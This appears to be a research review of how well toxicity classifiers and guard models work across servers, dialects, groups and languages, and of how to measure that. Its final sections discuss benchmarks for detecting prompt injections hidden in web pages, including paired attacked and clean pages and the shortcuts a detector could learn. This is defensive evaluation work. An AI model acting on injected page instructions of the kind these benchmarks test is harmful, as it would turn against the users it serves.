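The researchers trained a separate classifier for each server, using a simple kind that counts words because many servers run on very cheap computers. They scored it by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for toxic posts and the F1 for harmless ones. With labels for 80% of a server's posts, the average score was 0.84. Few volunteers could label that many, so the researchers also tried smaller numbers. The average score was 0.52 with 500 labelled posts and 0.75 with 10,000. If 12% of posts are toxic, a filter that never flags anything scores 0.47, so 500 labels were almost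 useless for this kind of classifier. Labelling 10,000 posts at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. A modern language model would need far fewer examples, but also a more powerful computer.

Administrators can't get around this by using the content warnings people add to their own posts. These warnings agreed with Perspective's labels about as often as they would by chance, partly because people also put warnings on things like news about wars.

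Some servers' classifiers worked well on other servers. The one from kitty.social averaged 0.89 elsewhere, but the one from the adult server averaged only 0.69, compared with 0.95 on its own posts. Bin Zia and colleagues therefore built ModPair, a system that helps each server choose which classifiers to borrow. Servers exchange summaries of how often they use each word, and each one downloads the classifiers of the three servers most similar to it. A post counts as toxic if at least two of the three classifiers flag it. This raised the average to 0.89, better than servers achieved with their own classifiers, and no administrator had to share posts or labels.

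That result is probably too optimistic. Servers copy one another's posts, so the borrowed classifiers may have been trained on some of the test posts. And because every label came from Perspective, the test covers differences in vocabulary but not disagreements about what is harmful. To imitate such disagreements, the researchers relabelled all posts on each server's favourite topic as harmless, which reduced ModPair's average by only 2.2%. Real administrators' disagreements are unlikely to divide so neatly by topic. Two administrators might both allow talk about sex but object to different jokes.

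### Borrowed tools and the end of Perspective

Few people who run small servers have any training in trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. At a fediverse conference described in *T&S Across the Fediverse* (Blaede, 2026), Blaede asked a room of about 30 people who was familiar with the field, and two raised their hands. Evan Prodromou, who helped design the protocol that connects the servers, said at the conference that moderators work mostly by hand. He said this was partly because many early users were LGBTQ people and political dissidents, who felt that automated systems on other platforms had worked against them.

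Small sites that use a filter usually choose one built by someone else, and many chose Jigsaw's Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. On a support page for the forum software Discourse, staff advise forum owners who used Perspective to switch to a general language model. One owner replied that an older version of Google's Gemini Flash wasn't good enough for their community.

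A forum that hid comments with a Perspective score above 0.8 can't assume that 0.8 means the same thing when it switches to another classifier. It needs labelled posts of its own to choose a new threshold, and many forums have none.

ROOST, a nonprofit founded in 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, gives away safety software. Its program Coop gives moderators a dashboard for reviewing reported posts, and its program Osprey automatically applies rules to posts and accounts. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. ROOST also promotes a growing set of free guard models, some small enough to run on modest hardware. A server for one family is still unlikely to run all this itself, so fediverse developers are working on a standard that would let servers subscribe to a shared safety provider.

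Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* noted when ROOST launched that each platform still has to write its own rules. A free model also doesn't come with an error rate for a particular forum. ROOST has begun to address this for child sexual abuse material. In November 2026, it announced an independent study of how accurately existing tools detect such material, which will include a guide to evaluating the tools.

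### Putting a platform's own rules in the prompt

Guard models that follow a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, could remove much of the need for retraining. They appeal to small services because writing a page of rules is much easier than labelling 10,000 posts.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed their model, CoPE, to apply the policy it is given rather than a general sense of what is offensive. They wrote strict and lenient versions of each policy and trained the model on the same posts under different versions. A post could violate one version and be acceptable under another, so the model had to use the policy to get both right. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. In its developers' own tests, on policies and posts held out of training, it reached an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech and 0.73 for harassment, compared with 0.87 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, a much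 larger but now old model. They tested it only in English.

Accuracy also varies with the test set and the wording of the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that judged 89% of cases correctly on one set of user-written policies and 72% on another. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), rewriting a hate-speech policy in a different style changed accuracy by about five percentage points.

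Rules with exceptions are harder to apply. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built *SafePyramid*, a test with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29, and the third expresses similar rules in invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the rules a conversation broke, usually five to seven.

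| Model | How it received the rules | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores make the models look worse than they are. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time would get all of them right in only about half of the conversations, and a forum that only needs to know whether to remove a post can tolerate some confusion about which rule it broke. Newer models would probably score higher. The free guard model became far more useful when it judged one rule at a time, but this meant running it about 29 times per conversation, and someone had already matched each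 rule with its exceptions for the test.

A model may also keep using its original standard of harm after being given a platform's definition. Casanova and colleagues gave nine language models posts from social networks, games, news sites and forums, at first naming only the kind of content to find. Adding the right definition, some examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the models' mistakes. When the researchers supplied a definition from the wrong platform, the models changed their answers but reported about the same confidence, so a forum couldn't use confidence to detect a badly written policy. The models were old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1.

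The same study tested a way to compare models without labelled posts. It asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a post toxic, then measured how similar the answer was to the platform's definition. Models with more similar answers tended to label posts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. That correlation is too weak to guarantee a good choice, but the test could help a forum decide which models to try first.

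Alipour and colleagues ran the closest test to a small community's real decisions. They gave six models a Reddit community's name, description and rules, then asked whether its moderators had approved or removed a comment. Half of the comments had been removed, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.61 on decisions that no other moderator had disputed and 0.51 where moderators had disagreed.

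The models received only the comment and not the discussion around it, which made the task difficult. Nearly 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and a comment's own text may not show that. The communities were also mostly political or controversial. Still, about one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE only on policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly the same verdicts, and many community rules would not meet that standard.

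## Who is wrongly blocked and who is left unprotected?

Over-flagging mostly hurts the people who wrote the flagged text or are described in it, while under-protection hurts the targets of abuse. The same person can suffer both. For example, a gay teenager might have their jokes removed from a forum where threats against them stay up. But researchers usually study the two errors separately, so showing that they affect the same people takes further evidence.

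### Sentences about transgender people and women

The broadest recent evidence on over-flagging comes from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), which tested four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from 102,727 English documents in a Common Crawl snapshot. Each sentence mentions a gender identity or a nationality, or names a person whose gender and country of birth the auditors could look up. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each filter or model flagged.

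| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| List of sexual terms used to clean C4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT, trained on banned Reddit communities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
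| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

All three guard models and the list of sexual terms flagged transgender people and women more often. None of the other three filters flagged transgender people more often, and two flagged them slightly less often. The pattern therefore seems to depend on how strongly a system reacts to sexual language.

These flag rates include both correct flags and false positives. Some web text about women and transgender people is pornography or advertising for sex, which many developers want to remove. If 60% of sentences about one group and 40% of sentences about another came from such pages, a perfect filter for sexual content would show a gap of 20 points. The auditors did not publish human verdicts for each group, so nobody can tell how much of the measured gap is error.

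The choice of sentences adds to the uncertainty. According to the audit, the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That would leave out most ordinary biographies and news reports, so the rates would be weak evidence of how guard models handle those. The figures also don't fit this description. If each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. Either the sample included other sentences or the auditors used different thresholds to select sentences than to calculate the rates.

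The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and the list of sexual terms flagged 99.3%. The audit doesn't give the number of sentences for each region, but there must be at least about 445 for Central Americans, because a smaller sample couldn't produce both the slur list's rate of 0.2% and HateBERT's rate of 0.4%.

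Repeated text is a bigger worry, because the auditors describe no check for it. If spammers had copied one sex advert across hundreds of pages, nearly every sentence would set off the list of sexual terms and the guard models, but very few would set off classifiers trained on insults. The results look much like this, with Dolma's classifier flagging only 8.1% of sentences. Until someone rules out repetition, these results are weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

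### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students interning with the team read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models flagged.

The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. But both wanted to keep most of them, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

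kappa = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

That is only moderate agreement. If the students were about equally strict, each would have rejected around 17% of the sentences, but both would have rejected the same sentence in only about 9% of cases. The published figures of around 90% are therefore probably the share of sentences that at least one student accepted. If one rejection had been enough to remove a sentence, about 76% would have remained.

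The auditors also deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, so 88.5% does not estimate how much of the text removed across the web is harmless. The guard models received each sentence as if a user had sent it to a chatbot, which differs from choosing training data. Still, even 76% would be a high share of false alarms, and some of the errors are hard to defend. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and all four filters passed an advert for cannabis sweets.

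### Whose pages and pictures developers remove

Developers also filter out pages that look badly written or don't seem to be in the right language. These filters help determine what a guard model's underlying language model learns, though they aren't meant to detect harm. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose pages these filters remove. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract the owner's occupation, interests and location, and ran ten filters on another page from each site.

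In a simulation that removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, one quality classifier, trained to give high scores to text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. In another simulation that kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak.

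Powerful groups did not always fare better. A set of common quality rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its filter scores.

Location mattered more for the language filters. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with Eastern Asia as an English page associated with Northern Europe. Every language filter still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some of the Eastern Asian pages also contained Chinese text, and the software sometimes mistook English paragraphs full of foreign names for another language. A Taipei shop's English page could therefore be left out of an English dataset because the shop added a Chinese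 translation.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) is a similar audit of a filter for captioned pictures. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matches its picture, and keeps the best-matching 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

The researchers also used face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures with one visible face. The software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already less common became rarer. This doesn't require a large bias. Based on their figures, about 29% of the pictures labelled male passed the filter, compared with about 25% of those labelled female. The software's guesses about gender can be wrong,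 and captions may match their pictures less well on some sites for reasons unrelated to who is pictured.

Ziems and colleagues still cite *AboutMe* in 2026 as evidence that quality filters exclude communities. But they also describe a newer method that neither of the two audits tested, in which developers ask a language model to rate pages against a written definition of quality.

Filters for sexual images are closer to the safety filters most people encounter. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three of them on harmless photographs, and all three flagged women more often than men, by up to 17.9 percentage points. Many of the flagged women were playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. But the filters also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, so over-flagging doesn't always affect the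 group with less power. Leu and colleagues could not measure how often the filters missed sexual images because they lacked suitable labelled images.

### African American English and other dialects

Dialect bias is the best-documented kind of over-flagging. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. In one, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. In the other, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tested. The labels were part of the problem, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

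Language models are trained on few examples of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and attributes part of the shortage to filtering. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports tests of 16 newer filters on the dialect, prompted by earlier evidence that the C4 word list removed a disproportionate amount of it.

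Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make a filter fairer. In a small demonstration, *How AI Fails* (2025) shows that a toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for African American English at almost every threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms for everyone but leave most of the gap between dialects.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other varieties. The table shows results for NSFW-T, an openly available classifier.

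| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% |

In African American English, false alarms rose by about 17 percentage points and correct flags by about 16, as if the classifier's threshold had been lowered. A higher threshold for that dialect might correct much of this, but the service would first have to guess how its users speak, which many of them would resent. In Chicano English, false alarms rose by 28 points and correct flags by less than 5, so the classifier had become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

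Other dialects and filters gave different results. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Indian English about as often as in standard English, and in Jamaican English about half as often. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful prompts in dialect, catching 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0% in standard English.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of each prompt had changed as much as it did when the prompt was written in dialect. The filters responded differently to typos and to dialect, so they were reacting to something about the dialects themselves.

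Retraining NSFW-T on equal numbers of examples from all six varieties removed the gap without increasing the total amount of data. This supports the coverage explanation, though the new examples may also have taught the classifier to ignore misleading features of dialect. The improvement may be smaller with real users, because a language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing. One rewritten prompt includes "through da window" and "shallow depth o' field", which few speakers would type. Kim and colleagues checked that the prompts kept their meaning, but that doesn't show that people write this way.

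### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Some of the worst known failures to protect people happened in Myanmar, where Facebook was the main social network. Progressive Voice's *Hate Speech Ignited* (2020), written jointly by 19 organisations, describes how nationalists, politicians and the military presented Muslims and other minorities as threats to a Buddhist nation. Especially violent campaigns targeted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and after the army's 2017 operations in Rakhine State. Many people trusted what they read on Facebook, partly because government bodies and large news outlets used it to reach the public.

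Sabadin and colleagues cite two investigations. The consultancy BSR, working for Facebook, concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, failed to detect and properly respond to content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms spread that content further.

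A classifier's misses can explain only part of why people see harmful posts. For a harmful post to come down, a filter or a user has to find it, and a reviewer has to reach it in time and judge it correctly. Suppose a filter finds 90% of harmful posts, reviewers reach 30% of those in time, and they judge 70% of them correctly. Only 19% of the harmful posts come down, and a filter that found every one would raise that to just 21%. If the ranking system also shows the remaining posts to three times as many people, total views are about 2.4 times what they would have been with no removals and no boost from ranking.

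Progressive Voice describes several such weaknesses in Myanmar. People reposted material after Facebook removed it, and some moderators knew too little about local politics or were prejudiced. The Zawgyi encoding is the only problem it lists that clearly affected what a classifier could read. Hate speech also spread through DVDs, pamphlets and rallies, where no online filter could have stopped it.

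Classifiers seem to have found little of the hate speech that Facebook removed in Myanmar in late 2017, since the company detected only 13% of it proactively. Users and local organisations presumably reported the rest. A more accurate Burmese classifier would probably have helped, but mistakes by an existing one were not the main reason for the failure. The causes in Ethiopia are harder to separate, because Amnesty's conclusion, as Sabadin and colleagues report it, covers detection, response and ranking together.

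### Commercial filters and implied hatred

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with over five million queries to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. All five often missed hatred expressed through stereotypes or insinuation, especially against LGBTQ people. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that condemn hatred, and harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people.

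On a collection of real posts with many implied stereotypes, Perspective missed 55% of the hateful posts and OpenAI's service missed 53%. Google's service missed only 22% but flagged half of the harmless posts. It also flagged 385 of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people, half of which were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The results for LGBTQ people depended heavily on how people expressed the hatred. On short posts with explicit hatred, Amazon's service had an AUC of 0.90 for this group and OpenAI's had 0.95. On machine-written statements that mostly implied the hatred, Amazon's fell to 0.69 and Microsoft's was 0.49, no better than guessing. OpenAI's still reached 0.86, so poor results on implied hatred are not inevitable. (For each group, Hartmann and colleagues mixed its texts with an equal number from the whole collection before calculating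 the AUC.)

These were controlled tests, so they show what the services would miss but not whether anyone was hurt as a result. The services may also have improved since 2024.

### The cost of looser filters

Filters that over-flag comments about a group also remove a lot of real abuse aimed at it, so loosening them, as is often suggested, would let more of that abuse through. To illustrate the trade-off, the table takes three services' error rates from Hartmann and colleagues' results on news-site comments and applies them to an invented set of 10,000 comments about a minority, 500 of them abusive.

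| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Abusive comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | About 314 (3.3%) | About 105 (20.9%) |
| Amazon | About 713 (7.5%) | About 41 (8.1%) |
| Google | About 5,548 (58.4%) | About 9 (1.8%) |

A site that switched from Amazon's service to Perspective would stop flagging about 400 harmless comments but let through 64 more abusive ones. Members of the minority might have fewer of their own comments wrongly flagged but see more abuse. Google's service would catch only about 32 more abusive comments than Amazon's but raise more than 4,800 extra false alarms, which almost no site would accept.

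These error rates cover all the comments in the test, so the actual rates for any particular group could differ. The test was also easier than ordinary moderation, because Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments on which every annotator agreed.

Loosening training-data filters also lets through more harmful text. The students in the June 2026 audit marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, and 32 because they objectified people by race. But the students wanted to keep 22 others, including an advert for escorts in Hyderabad, so that sex workers would remain visible. A filter that removed fewer sentences about women would keep more of those the students wanted to keep and more of those they wanted removed. The audit can't show whether a language model trained on the resulting data would describe women better or worse.

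### Do both errors fall on the same people?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection have one cause, but concede that most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations. Researchers have mainly documented over-flagging in varieties of English and under-protection in languages with little training data. When Sabadin and colleagues ran their own tests, one guard model, PolyGuard, made both errors unusually often in Arabic, but this result covers only one filter and one language.

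The evidence is strongest for LGBTQ people, because Hartmann and colleagues found both errors in the same commercial services. The June 2026 audit suggests the same for transgender people. The list of sexual terms flagged sentences about them more often than sentences about cisgender people, while the slur list flagged them less often. The auditors attribute the lower rate to the slur list's lack of vocabulary about transgender people. A developer who used both lists might therefore delete harmless sentences about transgender people and keep slurs against them. But the auditors didn't count the slurs that the list missed.

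The evidence for African American English is less direct. Kim and colleagues found that one filter over-flagged the dialect and another missed more harmful prompts written in it. But those prompts weren't aimed at the dialect's speakers, so missing one doesn't necessarily leave them unprotected.

A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues cite, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would tend to wrongly block African American English and let anti-Black language through, so both errors would harm the same community. However, the study measured people's ratings, not a filter's errors.

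*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) claims that speakers of low-resource languages are both wrongly blocked and left unprotected. Most of its evidence concerns chatbots. It cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, while its success at following instructions fell by 20 points. But a chatbot can fail to follow an instruction because it doesn't understand the language, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals. The paper also cites the 2024 study for claims about GPT-5, which came out later.

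The people a filter leaves unprotected may not be the ones who speak the language it handles poorly, as the case of Myanmar shows. Much of the hatred against the Rohingya came from Burman nationalists and was presumably in Burmese, the majority's language. A filter that missed hatred in Burmese would have left the Rohingya exposed, but if it wrongly blocked harmless Burmese posts, most of the people silenced would have belonged to the majority.

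## How should performance on uncommon pages be measured?

A filter's overall recall depends on where people encounter harmful pages, so different figures can be correct for different people. For example, a filter might catch 95% of harmful pages on popular sites and 60% on rarely visited ones. If 80% of people's visits to harmful pages are to popular sites, overall recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If only 30% are, the same filter's overall recall is 70.5%. For someone who encounters harm only on rarely visited sites, recall is 60% in both cases.

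### Which average to report

The case for weighting by traffic is that a harmful page does little damage if nobody opens it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this. Each day the company estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a policy:

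prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

When recall is weighted by views, one item with a million views counts as much as a million items with one view each. The drawback is that a group with little traffic barely affects the result. If rarely visited sites received 1% of harmful visits, the imaginary filter's recall on them could fall from 60% to zero while its overall recall dropped by only 0.6 percentage points.

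*High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) gives an example of this problem. The 25 accounts with the most flagged replies received 75.56% of all flagged replies. But 25 accounts chosen by the proportion of their replies that were flagged had a flagging rate about 1.85 times as high as the first group in data held back for checking. A team that monitored only the first group would cover most of the abuse but miss some of the accounts where it was most concentrated.

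Traffic figures also count a view of a crude insult the same as a visit to a page that steals someone's savings. Weighting visits by harm corrects this. If each harmful visit to a rarely visited site does three times as much damage as one to a popular site, the filter's 88% becomes 80%. But people would have to agree on the multiplier, and a company that sets its own severity weights has some control over its score.

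Weighting can change a real result just as much. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) took about 111 posts for each of nine labels that the social network Bluesky applies to harmful posts, and judged for themselves whether the posts were harmful. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7%, a figure that treats the nine labels equally. Weighting the labels by how often Bluesky used them in 2025 raises the precision to about 95%, because "porn" accounts for 71% of the labels and the researchers agreed with every example of it. They agreed with only 51% of the "rude" labels, which might matter more to someone whose post was given that label, though they judged replies without seeing the rest of the conversation.

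For languages, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a formula that covers a range of positions:

weight of a language = (its speakers)^τ / sum of (speakers)^τ over all languages

With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0, every language does. Suppose a filter's recall is 95% in a language with a billion speakers, 80% in one with 100 million and 60% in one with a million. Its average recall is 93.6% at τ = 1, 90.7% at τ = 0.5 and 78.3% at τ = 0. The choice of τ also affects which languages a developer should improve first. When Blasi and colleagues studied tasks such as translation, though not safety filters, counting speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first, an intermediate value put languages such as Amharic and Yoruba first, and counting languages put those of very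 small communities, such as North Sami, first.

Recall should arguably be reported for the worst-served group because an average can hide how poorly the filter works for them. A person who reads only Amharic depends on the filter's recall in Amharic, however high it is in English. But the worst-served group may be very small, and the effort spent on it might protect far more people elsewhere. Companies could avoid much of this dispute by publishing each group's recall and size, so that readers could calculate whichever average they wanted.

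The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires accuracy figures for each official EU language, which leaves out Burmese, Amharic and Hindi. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report the share of its removals that were not overturned on appeal, and improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. All three work at Meta, which has to comply with these rules.

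### Noise in the gap between languages

Measuring fairness by the gap between the best- and worst-served languages tends to overstate the unfairness, because chance widens the gap. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests of a filter with a true error rate of 10% in every language. With ten languages and 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

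This follows from the ordinary sampling error of a percentage. With 100 cases, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points

If a filter works equally well in ten languages and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 9.2 points on average (3.08 standard errors × 3 points). Measuring more languages widens this gap because there are more chances of an extreme result.

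| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing four times as many cases only halves the gap. Chance has probably also raised the measured error rate of the language at the bottom of such a ranking, so that rate is likely to be lower on a fresh set of cases.

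Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of unequal performance are too high for this reason, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they could calculate the excess exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the simulation with 100 cases per language, the true variance is zero but the measured variance averages 9 squared points. A researcher can estimate the variance that noise adds and subtract it. When Lum and colleagues corrected for noise on a real income dataset, differences that had appeared statistically significant no longer were.

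Researchers often put an interval around a result with a method called the bootstrap. For each language, a program draws 100 cases at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps becomes the interval. This works for many statistics but not for this gap, because the measured error rates already differ by chance and redrawing the cases adds more random variation. If all ten languages have the same true rate, the redrawn gaps average roughly 13 points, even further from zero than the original 9.2. The interval can't extend below zero to make up for this, because the gap is never negative. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, a nominal 95% interval never included a true gap of zero, and included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

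A permutation test estimates how large a gap between the highest and lowest error rates chance would produce if language made no difference. For a filter tested on 100 cases in each of ten languages, a program pools the 1,000 results, shuffles them, assigns 100 to each language and calculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect if the filter worked equally well in every language, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the measured one. If the overall error rate is 10%, more than one shuffle in ten would produce a gap of at least 12 points, so a measured gap of 12 points would be weak evidence of unequal treatment.

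If many cases share a sentence template, the program has to shuffle whole templates, because a filter that gets one case wrong will probably get the others wrong too. In the eleven-language hate-speech test, shuffling whole templates made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large for missed hate speech. The larger Qwen3Guard's 68.6-point gap in misses was still far above the 23.5 points expected by chance, but its 11.2-point gap in false alarms was no larger than chance would produce.

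### How many cases a test needs

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how large a test should be. If the error rate is 10% in most languages and 20% in one, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate in that one language is 15%, the test needs about 800. Harmful and harmless cases each require these numbers, so a test of 20 languages would need 8,000 cases to detect a 10-point difference in either kind of error, and 32,000 to detect a 5-point difference.

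Many tests of uncommon content are small. WebGuard's rarely visited sites have only about 50 high-risk actions, and UbuntuGuard has 39 items in Nyanja. Researchers often leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which hides the results for the people they most need to know about.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes an alternative for groups with fewer than 25 cases. One medical dataset in the paper has 5,000 patients, including 620 women over 80, of whom only six are Hispanic. A statistical model can combine those six cases with data from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients. Someone testing filters could similarly estimate results for Nyanja partly from related languages. The estimate would be steadier than one from 39 Nyanja items alone, but it could hide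 a problem specific to Nyanja, such as a word that is an insult only in that language.

### Attacked pages and their clean copies

A large test can still give misleading results if its harmful and harmless pages differ in some irrelevant way. To address this in BrowseSafe++, the prompt-injection benchmark with four views of each page, Chen and colleagues made pairs of pages. For each pair, they took a page containing an injection and had a language model replace its private details and brand names. One copy of the rewritten page includes the original injection, and the other omits it.

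A detector that had only learned to associate forums with attacks would flag an attacked forum page and its clean copy equally often, so its recall would equal its false-positive rate and its AUC would be 0.5. Comparing attacked pages with their clean copies also reveals detectors that flag too much. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, caught about 98% of attacks in HTML but also flagged 67% of the clean copies.

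*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched harmful and harmless texts by category. For emails and messages, it compared 31 texts written for an attack with 173 harmless ones from two public spam collections. This matching prevents a detector from succeeding merely by distinguishing, for example, emails from image captions. But the attacks and harmless messages come from different sources and may differ in age, topic and style, so a detector could learn to tell the sources apart.

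Pairing each injected page with a clean copy does not remove every shortcut a detector could learn. In 24.4% of the pairs in BrowseSafe++, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The clean copy lacks the English text, so a detector trained on these pairs could learn to treat English on a Thai page as a warning sign. It would then raise false alarms on the many Thai sites that quote English or carry English adverts.

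Precision on such a test also needs careful interpretation, because half the pages contain attacks. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, reports a cautious estimate of precision under realistic conditions by combining the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false-positive rate. For instance, a filter that flags none of 200 harmless messages has a measured precision of 100%, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.9%. If its recall could be as low as 90% and only 1% of messages are harmful, its precision in use could be as low as about 33%.

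### The languages in BrowseSafe++

The test set of BrowseSafe++ has 9,175 pairs. For each of eleven languages, the table shows how many pairs have a page in that language and how many have an injection in it. Some pages and injections contain more than one language and are counted under each.

| Language | Pairs with pages in it | Pairs with injections in it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,206 | 8,350 |
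| Russian | 748 | 123 |
| Spanish | 557 | 314 |
| Portuguese | 388 | 147 |
| Chinese | 347 | 73 |
| French | 252 | 158 |
| Arabic | 93 | 16 |
| Hindi | 82 | 4 |
| Burmese | 3 | 0 |
| Amharic | 1 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 |

Only the first six languages have at least 200 pages, roughly enough to detect a 10-point shortfall, and only English has 800. A detector that caught every attack in the three Burmese pairs could still have a true recall as low as about 44%.

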